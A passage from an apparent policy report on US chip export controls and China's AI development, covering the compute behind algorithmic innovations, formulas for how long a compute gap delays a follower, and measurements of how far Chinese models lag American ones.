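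Other Chinese developers describe a similar trade-off. Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said Chinese companies use most of their compute to deliver current projects, while OpenAI has plenty for exploring new designs. But he also thought scarcity forced Chinese teams to optimise in ways they otherwise wouldn't, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* said Chinese teams can improve on a proven approach with very few chips but seldom risk starting a new one. He blamed this reluctance on the economy, the business environment and culture.

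### How much compute past innovations took

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to measure how much compute it takes to discover algorithmic innovations. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

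A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model (about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP), would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which a short test can confirm. Several of those nine still needed a lot of hardware, because testing a way to divide work among hundreds of chips requires more than eight. By the figures in Barnett's catalogue, only 13 or 14 of the 36 would have fitted under both caps.

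China has far more compute than either cap would allow. Barnett therefore concludes that US-led export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because their existing hardware is probably sufficient. DeepSeek's published experiments support this. Its engineers developed five of the 17 innovations Barnett found in V3, and the experiments for those five took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total. At the speed of V3's training run, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could have run those experiments in eight days.

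The share of innovations that could still be developed under a compute cap is a poor measure of how much progress would continue, because some innovations matter far more than others. Several of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3's low costs were among the most expensive to develop.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the original experiments | Within the GPT-2 cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Yes |
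| FlashAttention (faster attention software) | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | No |
| FP8-LM (8-bit training) | 2023 | 1.1 × 10²³ | No |
| DeepSeek's mixture of small experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | No |
| Latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | No |

Barnett's figures also leave out unpublished failed experiments. If V3's final run took 10–23% of DeepSeek's research compute, as Denain and Wu estimate for other companies, the rest of the research used between 1.1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 to 55 times as much as the published experiments for the five innovations. That would have kept the same cluster busy for five months to more than a year. Some of this compute would have gone to other work, such as generating training data, but even a fraction of it is enough for a chip shortage to matter.

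Barnett points out that researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The published compute figures may therefore be higher than what developers needed, even though they understate what developers used.

The conclusion may also not hold for long. The compute used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s in 2028, and Barnett thinks caps at that level could slow progress. The data also cover only pre-training, so they leave out reinforcement learning, for which developers now use much more compute than in 2024.

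### Innovations that help at any scale

Developers also need compute to benefit from some innovations, even if discovering them took little. The Transformer would have stayed within both of Barnett's caps, but the MIT group found that its advantage grows with the size of the training run. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at large scale.

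The University of Chicago group first used earlier papers to estimate the gains from each innovation. It estimated 20–50× for the Transformer and 7–11× for mixture-of-experts, both of which are compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations gave much smaller gains. Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a model to keep training stable, and rotary position embeddings, which encode word order, each gave about 1.7×.

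The researchers then trained small copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one change at a time. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They measured the gain as:

gain = steps the unmodified model needs / steps the modified model needs

Both step counts are for reaching the same error, so a gain of 2 means that the change halves the compute required.

| Change | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
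|---|---|---|
| Heads share keys and values (compute-dependent) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compute-dependent) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention (compute-independent) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization (compute-independent) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings (compute-independent) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three compute-independent changes together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of steps but makes each one faster. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

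Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls can slow progress but not stop it, because developers could still improve their models with compute-independent methods. Their experiments support this only weakly. The combined gain from those methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so the methods don't look independent of compute. The two compute-dependent changes produced no measured gain. The figures for these changes in the larger model are also doubtful, because with either change the model reached a lower error than the unmodified one in the same number of steps, which means a gain of at least 1 by the group's definition. The researchers did not test mixture-of-experts, and even their larger model was tiny by current standards.

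Much of DeepSeek-V3's low compute use comes from its mixture-of-experts design. If that design mainly helps in large training runs, DeepSeek could benefit from it only because it still had a lot of compute. A mild chip shortage may encourage developers to look for such methods, but a severe one would keep them from finding the methods or gaining much from them.

### Other reasons for Chinese efficiency

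Developers with plenty of chips also look for efficient methods, because better methods let them train better models with the same hardware. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek, 10 of them from the US or Europe. Those 10 include the FP8-LM system for 8-bit training and an early form of V3's method for predicting several tokens at once.

Chinese developers would have had to watch their costs even without the controls. China's software market is about a quarter the size of America's, according to Fortune (2026). The investor Jun Xu told the magazine that how much money can be made from AI depends on office workers' pay, which is much lower in China.

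The shortage also did not affect all Chinese developers in the same way. Liang's interviewer pointed out in mid-2024 that most of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors were still copying the design of Meta's Llama, when DeepSeek had already published latent attention. Liang thought this was because Chinese companies lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people, not because they lacked capital.

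The clearest effect of the controls on DeepSeek's engineering was its work to cope with the H800's slow links. A company with H100s would have had much less reason to write DualPipe or to limit each token to four servers. But V3 saved far more compute by activating only a small share of its parameters for each token, and slow links made that design harder to train. The controls changed what DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but nobody has shown that the controls led to enough extra efficiency to make up for the missing chips.

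### Self-reliance in chips

The backfire argument is more convincing for hardware. A model developer can use a better method as soon as someone publishes it, but a chipmaker needs years of sales to pay for better products, and the controls keep Huawei's strongest competitor partly out of the Chinese market. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who supports the controls, said in January 2025 that they had put China on high alert about chips and given suppliers everywhere a reason to avoid American components (Fortune, 2025). In her view, that harm was already done, and the US should now make sure the controls worked.

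*US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, September 2026) describes a report that reached a similar conclusion to Huang's. It found that Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions, which helped China remove weak points in its supply chain. To credit the controls with this, we would need to know how far China would have got without them. Comparing restricted and unrestricted companies would help, but the 2022 rules covered the whole country at once, so there is no obvious Chinese control group.

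Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan called for making far more high-tech components at home. Lim (2025) recounts in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls, thanks to open-source design* that the US barred Huawei from buying advanced components in 2019. Huawei's later progress may therefore owe more to that ban than to the rules on AI chips.

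Recent behaviour also suggests that China would pursue self-reliance even if it could buy American chips. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, just as the US was allowing sales again. Huawei's top scientist, Liao, said each side has to build its own complete supply chain even without serious clashes between them, according to The Star's *Huawei's top scientist warns of chip limit Nvidia will soon face* (2026). But both examples come after several years of controls, which may have hardened this attitude.

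The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy and improve Chinese chips. In the leaked minutes, Liang says DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support a domestic hardware industry, and that it can get some "noncompliant chips" elsewhere. Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, according to ChinaTalk. With unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, DeepSeek would have had less reason to spend its engineers' time on Ascend software.

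But the US also restricts the equipment and memory that Huawei and its suppliers need. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that such measures can at best slow Huawei and the foundry SMIC. For now, these restrictions matter more than the extra demand, because Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. Additional orders can pay for new factories, but they don't relieve the shortages of EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory that limit its output.

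## How long a compute gap delays a follower

A developer that cannot make up for a shortage of chips today may still reach the leader's current capabilities later, because the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. How long this takes depends on the size of the compute gap, how fast methods improve and how fast the developer's own chip supply grows.

### The access and performance effects

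Pilz and colleagues point out that better efficiency has two effects at once. A given level of performance takes less compute, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). The same compute also yields higher performance, including for the developers that have the most of it (the performance effect). For example, Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* argued that American companies could apply DeepSeek's published methods to far larger clusters and get further than DeepSeek had.

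The idea comes from earlier work on data. Many people expected that AI systems able to learn from less data would let small firms challenge the companies with the largest datasets. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, found this only partly correct. In one version of their model, a better method works as if it multiplied everyone's data by the same factor k:

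new performance = f(k × d)

Here d is the amount of data and f converts data into performance. If k is 4, a firm with 1 million examples does as well as it once would have with 4 million, and a firm with 100 million does as well as it would have with 400 million, so the larger firm is still ahead. The larger firm may even earn more from the improvement, since a 5% rise in users' activity is worth more to a company with more users.

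Pilz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to compute. They imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches Capability X first, then the company and finally the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two cannot reach.

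This result assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the better methods at the same time, and that nobody can use a model that someone else trained. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. Leaders also keep methods secret, so those methods improve only the leaders' own performance. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this information about GPT-4 in 2023.

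Open-weight models give a capability to people who could never have trained the model themselves. Distillation also mainly widens access, since it helps a developer catch up but not take the lead.

The leader's advantage can also disappear if performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more compute can barely improve on that. But a leader may keep its market after losing its technical advantage, for example by building its model into products that people already use. And where one side's gain is the other's loss, as in high-speed trading, a tiny advantage can be worth a lot.

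### Calculating the delay

Suppose the leader has just reached a capability that takes C FLOP, and the follower has 1/G of the leader's compute, or C/G. Efficiency improves a-fold a year, so after t years the capability takes only C/aᵗ. Meanwhile, the follower's compute grows b-fold a year, to (C/G) × bᵗ. The follower catches up with that capability when the two amounts are equal:

(C/G) × bᵗ = C/aᵗ

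(ab)ᵗ = G

t = ln G / ln(ab)

If a = 2.8, which corresponds to a halving of the required compute every eight months, and b is assumed to be 2.5, a tenfold gap delays the follower by ln 10 / ln 7 = 1.18 years, or about 14 months. Each doubling of the gap adds about four months, whatever its initial size. Under strict enforcement, Rhodium's national gap would double from 6x to 12x. If the gap between two developers doubled in the same way, the follower would fall only about four months further behind.

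If the follower's compute does not grow (b = 1), the same tenfold gap delays it by about 27 months. So a control that halves a company's chips once delays it by four months, while one that stops the company from adding chips delays it by about a year more than the gap alone would.

A follower whose compute grows more slowly than the leader's also falls further behind each year. If the leader's compute grows c-fold a year, the delay for each new capability lengthens by ln(c/b) / ln(ab) years every year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Against a leader growing fourfold, a follower growing 2.5-fold would fall behind by another three months each year. A follower with no compute growth would fall behind by another 16 months each year, so it would need 28 months to match 12 months of the leader's progress.

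The formula also works in reverse. A follower that is eight months behind has an effective gap of:

G = 7^(8/12) ≈ 3.7

In other words, the follower performs as if it had a little over a quarter of the leader's compute. This effective gap can be smaller than the gap in chips if the follower uses distillation or has better methods, or if the leader spends more of its compute on serving customers. It can also be larger. Liang estimated in 2024 that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute for the same result. If he was right, a tenfold gap in chips would be a fortyfold effective gap, and the delay would be 23 months instead of 14.

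### Better values for a and b

These numbers are illustrative, and the value of a is very uncertain. At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho's second study, puts many tests on a single scale to compare models across time, and its main estimate is sixfold. Ho's best guess was tenfold, with 50-fold at the top of the range. The table shows what each value implies.

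| Efficiency gain per year (a) | Delay from a tenfold gap, b = 2.5 | Delay from a tenfold gap, b = 1 | Added by each doubling of the gap, b = 2.5 | Effective gap implied by an 8-month lag, b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20 months | 59 months | 6.0 months | 2.5 |
| 2.8 | 14 months | 27 months | 4.3 months | 3.7 |
| 6 | 10 months | 15 months | 3.1 months | 6.1 |
| 10 | 9 months | 12 months | 2.6 months | 8.5 |
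| 50 | 6 months | 7 months | 1.7 months | 25 |

The faster efficiency improves, the less a chip control delays a follower. At Ho's best guess for the rate of improvement, a tenfold compute gap would by itself produce a lag of about eight months, so a lag of that length would not be evidence that the follower is unusually clever. At a rate of 2.8-fold, the same lag would need some further explanation, such as distillation. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, which implies an effective gap of about 3-fold at the slower rate and 6.5-fold at Ho's.

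Combining the fastest estimates of a with a separate saving from distillation could count the same savings twice. Some of those estimates track the least compute that any model has used to reach a given score, and distilled models may be among those that set the records.

There is no good figure for b, because few followers publish their total compute. DeepSeek's largest known training run roughly tripled between V3 in December 2024 and V4-Pro in 2026. Moonshot's K3 took over three times as much compute per token as K2 had a year earlier. Both increases are consistent with a b between 2 and 3, but a company can enlarge its training runs faster than its stock of chips by taking chips from other work. The November 2026 rule on remote access could lower b.

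### How much of the follower's progress comes from the leader

The formula assumes that better methods keep arriving at the same rate whatever the leader does. But a follower gets many of its methods from the leader, and would have fewer to copy if the leader stopped or became more secretive.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this directly. Each month the follower gains a fixed amount r from its own research, and also closes a fraction δ of the remaining capability gap D by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after:

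T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δD/r)

The follower gains less from the leader as the gap closes, so its progress slows. A leader that is six months ahead can therefore stop for longer than six months before losing its lead. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. The full model, in which compute keeps growing, fits both figures only if 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader.

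If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. Two followers with the same visible lag can therefore differ greatly in how well they would do alone. Gan's figures follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not measurements of the United States and China.

### When delay becomes prevention

The formula gives a finite delay as long as ab is greater than 1. A follower whose compute never grows will eventually reach any fixed capability if efficiency keeps improving. But a long enough delay amounts to prevention in practice, and under some conditions better efficiency doesn't help at all.

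Some methods help only in large training runs, so the yearly efficiency gain, a, may be lower for a small developer than for a large one. By Epoch AI's calculation, the MIT group's results imply a gain of 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ FLOP, and the gain would be smaller at lower compute. If a follower whose compute did not grow gained only 1.6-fold a year, it would need nearly five years to overcome a tenfold gap. Some methods may be useless below a certain model size. Ho thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been wasted effort.

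Scale-dependent methods are a serious obstacle for a university group, but less so for the leading Chinese companies, whose training runs are already large. They are more likely to lengthen these companies' delay than to make it permanent.

A capability might also need some minimum amount of compute, M, whatever the method. Better algorithms would then not help a follower below that minimum, and a would drop out of the formula:

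t = ln(M / follower's compute) / ln b

If a capability requires a minimum amount of compute that efficiency gains cannot lower, a follower with a tenth of that amount would need 30 months to reach it if its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and would never reach it if its compute did not grow. Nobody has shown that any important capability has a minimum above what followers already have. The costs of older capabilities have kept falling. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. Costs must stop falling at some level, but existing data are not enough to identify it.

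The number of copies a developer can run is a firmer limit. A follower can train or download a model and still lack the chips to use it widely. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 connected chips. If those were H100s, a data centre at the November rule's threshold of about 760 could hold eleven such groups. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for about 26,000 groups. Each group can serve many users at once, but this doesn't change the ratio between the two totals.

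Just Security also notes that reasoning models get better when they spend longer on a problem. If companies come to use AI systems as workers, compute will limit both how many they can employ and how capable each one is. A follower short of chips would have to choose between running fewer copies and giving each copy less time per problem.

More efficient inference would let the follower run as many copies of a model as the leader once did. To match the leader's current number, the follower would also need its supply of chips to grow faster than the leader's, because the leader could use the same software on more chips.

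### Relative advantage and fixed thresholds

Controls on compute therefore do more to preserve an advantage over a rival than to keep a particular capability out of reach. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner similarly distinguishes policies with a "frontier target", which concern whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, from policies with a "fixed-capability target", which concern a specific ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Such an ability becomes cheaper to achieve every year after someone first achieves it.

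The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At the 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar used earlier, a run of that size costs $200 million, while a small group with $20,000 could afford 10²² FLOP, or 10,000 times less. With a constant budget and constant chip prices, the formula implies that the group would catch up with today's frontier after roughly four years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, and roughly nine years if it improved 2.8-fold. Scale-dependent methods would make the wait longer, but it could end at once if someone published a model with the same ability.

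Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of organisations that can build clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips.

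Some dangerous capabilities have never required frontier levels of compute. Pilz and colleagues point out that the first AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth as much as GPT-3, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. At the price above, that much compute costs about $200. Tucker and colleagues cite a system that could make a fake video of a person from as few as 32 frames of real footage.

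The same distinction applies to military uses. A drone that only has to recognise vehicles may need no more than an ordinary image classifier, which a country can train on a few old chips. Chip controls matter more where two sides' systems compete directly, as when each tries to find software flaws before the other, or where an army needs millions of copies of a system.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting who can develop AI blocks beneficial uses and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It recommends that societies prepare for advanced AI as well as try to control its spread.

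### Using the time to build defences

Even a temporary delay can be useful, because it gives people time to find out what a new model can do before many others have a similar one. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. To use this period, leaders have to test their models thoroughly and tell governments what they find, since they may otherwise discover some dangers only after release.

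Leaders can also use their better models for defence. A more capable model could find and help repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and a company with more chips could run more copies of it. Defence works less well in biology, where even an excellent model might not find a cure for a toxin someone designed with a weaker one.

Toner calls the available time an "adaptation buffer". It starts when experts can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. So both better forecasting and delaying the spread of models lengthen the buffer. During this time, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as examples, not as expert recommendations.

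For a tenfold gap with *a* between 2.8 and 10, the table gives a delay of 9 to 14 months, which is long enough to repair a lot of software but short for building vaccine factories. The delay shrinks as progress speeds up. Toner warns that several new dangers could arrive within a few years and leave too little time to adapt.

Chip controls on China lengthen this buffer only if Chinese companies would otherwise have been the ones to spread the capability. That is plausible, since many of them publish open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. But American and European companies also publish such models, and the controls do not delay those.

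A lead also gives the leader time to slow down. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead even if it puts less than 1% of its compute into making models more capable, as long as the follower's own research remains much weaker. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. The size of this benefit depends heavily on the scenario's assumptions, including a 75% chance that the leader causes a catastrophe by developing at full speed. The time available for a pause also shrinks as the follower adds chips. If both sides pause, a follower that initially needed 12 months to catch up would need 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two.

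### Whether self-improving AI would make a lead permanent

A delay would benefit the leader most if the follower could never catch up. AI systems already help to develop their successors. If they could do all the work, a leader a few months ahead might improve its models so quickly that its lead became decisive. Rhodium Group calls whether this will happen the fundamental question in the dispute over American chip controls.

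Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in compute, and that it could lose that advantage by delaying tighter rules. They add that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to require a slower pace, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Jensen Huang and others on the other side see self-improvement as another step in AI's normal development. They also think tighter controls would waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute.

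Supporters of export controls base their case on chips as well as timing. Epoch AI points out that a frontier company can use more copies of better models for its research, so its lead in capability could widen even if the ratio of its compute to a follower's stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch judged that this effect had so far been perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

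Whether AI progress would keep accelerating depends on how much better AI gets with each doubling of the research done so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of improvement. AI has to take over a growing share of research tasks, or the remaining human work will limit progress. It also has to get more work out of each chip, or a fixed number of chips will be spread over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates a return for each kind of improvement, defined so that progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips only if both returns are above 1.

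| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Return on taking over more tasks | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Return on work per chip | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the weaker return in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about its rate of progress accounted for almost half of the uncertainty in the result. This poorly known rate, which determines how soon a follower catches up, may therefore also determine whether the follower can be left behind permanently.

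A return only slightly above 1 would not make progress run away suddenly. If the lower return is r, each doubling of accumulated research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. At 1.07, each doubling takes about 5% less time than the last. If the first took six months, progress would need more than ten years to run away, and a follower would have plenty of time to copy methods or obtain chips. At 2.52, the top of the interval, each doubling would take about a third as long as the one before, and progress would run away in about nine months, so a six-month lead could be decisive.

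A follower with fewer chips would also take longer to complete each round. If research speed were proportional to compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would take ten times as long. Gan assumes that a fourfold increase in research compute only doubles the pace, in which case the follower would take about three times as long. Neither figure accounts for the time a follower could save by copying the leader's work.

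Ho has become more sceptical that an explosion will happen. Estimates of faster efficiency progress make one look more likely, but existing models leave out the possibility that much of that progress came from larger training runs, which automated researchers could not replace by thinking harder. Ho gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress if nobody can divide their work efficiently and combine the results.

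Past leads have not lasted either. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier company makes an advance, and others then work out what it did and catch up, as happened with reasoning models. But in those cases the leader had released its model, so rivals could study it and train on its answers. A company that used its best model only for its own research would give rivals much less to copy.

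Chips matter just as much if Ho's objection is right. If better AI needs ever larger training runs, a runaway lead is less likely, but a follower also can't catch up through research alone. Export controls would then preserve an ordinary lead of months or years for as long as they kept the follower's chip supply from growing as fast as the leader's.

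## How far behind the less-resourced developers have been

Most measurements put the best Chinese models four to ten months behind the best American ones. Estimates for the same model can differ by several months, partly because researchers count the months differently.

### How researchers measure a lag

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking lag from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current ability. The forward-looking lag, which the formula in the previous section calculates, is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability. Nearly all published measurements are of the backward-looking lag, because the forward-looking lag requires a forecast.

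A single test can mislead, so researchers combine many tests into one score with item response theory, a method originally developed to compare students in exams. In its simplest form, the chance p that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. Software finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses scores on whole tests instead of single tasks. It also gives each test a slope, because some tests separate models of similar ability better than others.

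Researchers then have to convert scores into months, and the result depends on the date they count from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150 on 7 August 2025, and the American record stayed close to that level until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November. K2.6 was more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5's release, but five months behind counting from the last day before the American record passed K2.6's score, which is the method Epoch AI uses.

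Another option is to fit a line to each country's record scores and measure the distance between the lines. Scaling01 prefers this because it depends less on which models happened to come out when, though it can hide a real break in the trend. The date of the measurement matters too. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* that China looks one day further behind each day without a Chinese release, then catches up at the next one.

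### Epoch AI's seven months and four months

Epoch AI calculated how far Chinese models lagged behind the leading models on each day from 2023 to late 2025, treating scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as equal. The lag averaged seven months and was never shorter than four. The longest lag was 14 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. In December 2025, every Chinese model was still behind OpenAI's o3, which was released that April.

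Epoch AI's data also include estimates of the compute in some of the final training runs.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

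Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of GPT-5 with about a sixteenth of the compute, although Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative. R1 scored about as high as Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. Developers that used far less compute in their final training runs have therefore lagged by only months.

A later study by Epoch AI covers open-weight models from January to May 2026 and finds an average lag of four months. This figure isn't directly comparable to the seven-month lag for Chinese models, because open-weight models also come from other countries and the later study used a more lenient test. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Requiring the open model's main score to be higher would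 raise the lag to six months.

The average difference in the same period was eight ECI points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI says the true lag may be longer because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

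The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), first evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025. It found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Two months later, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American models.

The most detailed result is for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) applied the simple form of item response theory to 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains, and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The table shows V4 Pro's results on nine of these benchmarks.

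| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
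| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All domains | Ability rating | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

On CAISI's rating scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

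DeepSeek's own tests made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows that the disagreement comes from tests DeepSeek left out of its report. V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on nearly all the science and mathematics tests, but it was 14 to 17 percentage points behind on three tests DeepSeek omitted: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek could not have trained on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, or on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles CAISI used, because neither set of questions was public.

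CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to rule out errors in its own set-up. Its weighting is easier to criticise, because each domain counts equally regardless of how many tests it contains. V4 Pro took only one hacking test and one abstract reasoning test, so those two results carry 40% of the weight, while the three mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro did best, share 20%. A different weighting would probably have given a shorter lag. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

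Outsiders cannot repeat the unpublished tests, and CAISI has a stake in the results. It belongs to the department that runs the export controls, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the 2025 evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". But part of the difference between CAISI's eight months and Epoch AI's four comes from how they measure the lag. By Epoch AI's method, a model that matched GPT-5 in late April 2026 would be about five months behind.

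### Why a small difference in scores can mean months

Stanford University's AI Index reported a much smaller gap in 2026, with the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one on a public leaderboard. Arena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, rates models by having people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

A percentage gap between such ratings has no fixed meaning. If the leader has 1,500 points, 2.7% is about 40 points, and people would prefer its answers about 56% of the time. Subtracting 1,000 points from every rating would leave that preference unchanged but make the gap 8%. A 56% preference can also occur despite a large difference in ability, because many questions are easy enough for both models to answer well. For example, people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini about as often.

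A developer's lag is the difference between its score and the leader's, divided by the rate at which the leader's score rises. If the top score on a leaderboard rises by 80 points a year, a developer 40 points behind is six months behind.

Differences between models also look smaller when scores are near a test's maximum. By CAISI's formula, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead would raise a score of 50% to 93%, but a score of 90% only to 99%. V4 Pro was six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond but 34 behind on PortBench.

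### The lag in hacking ability

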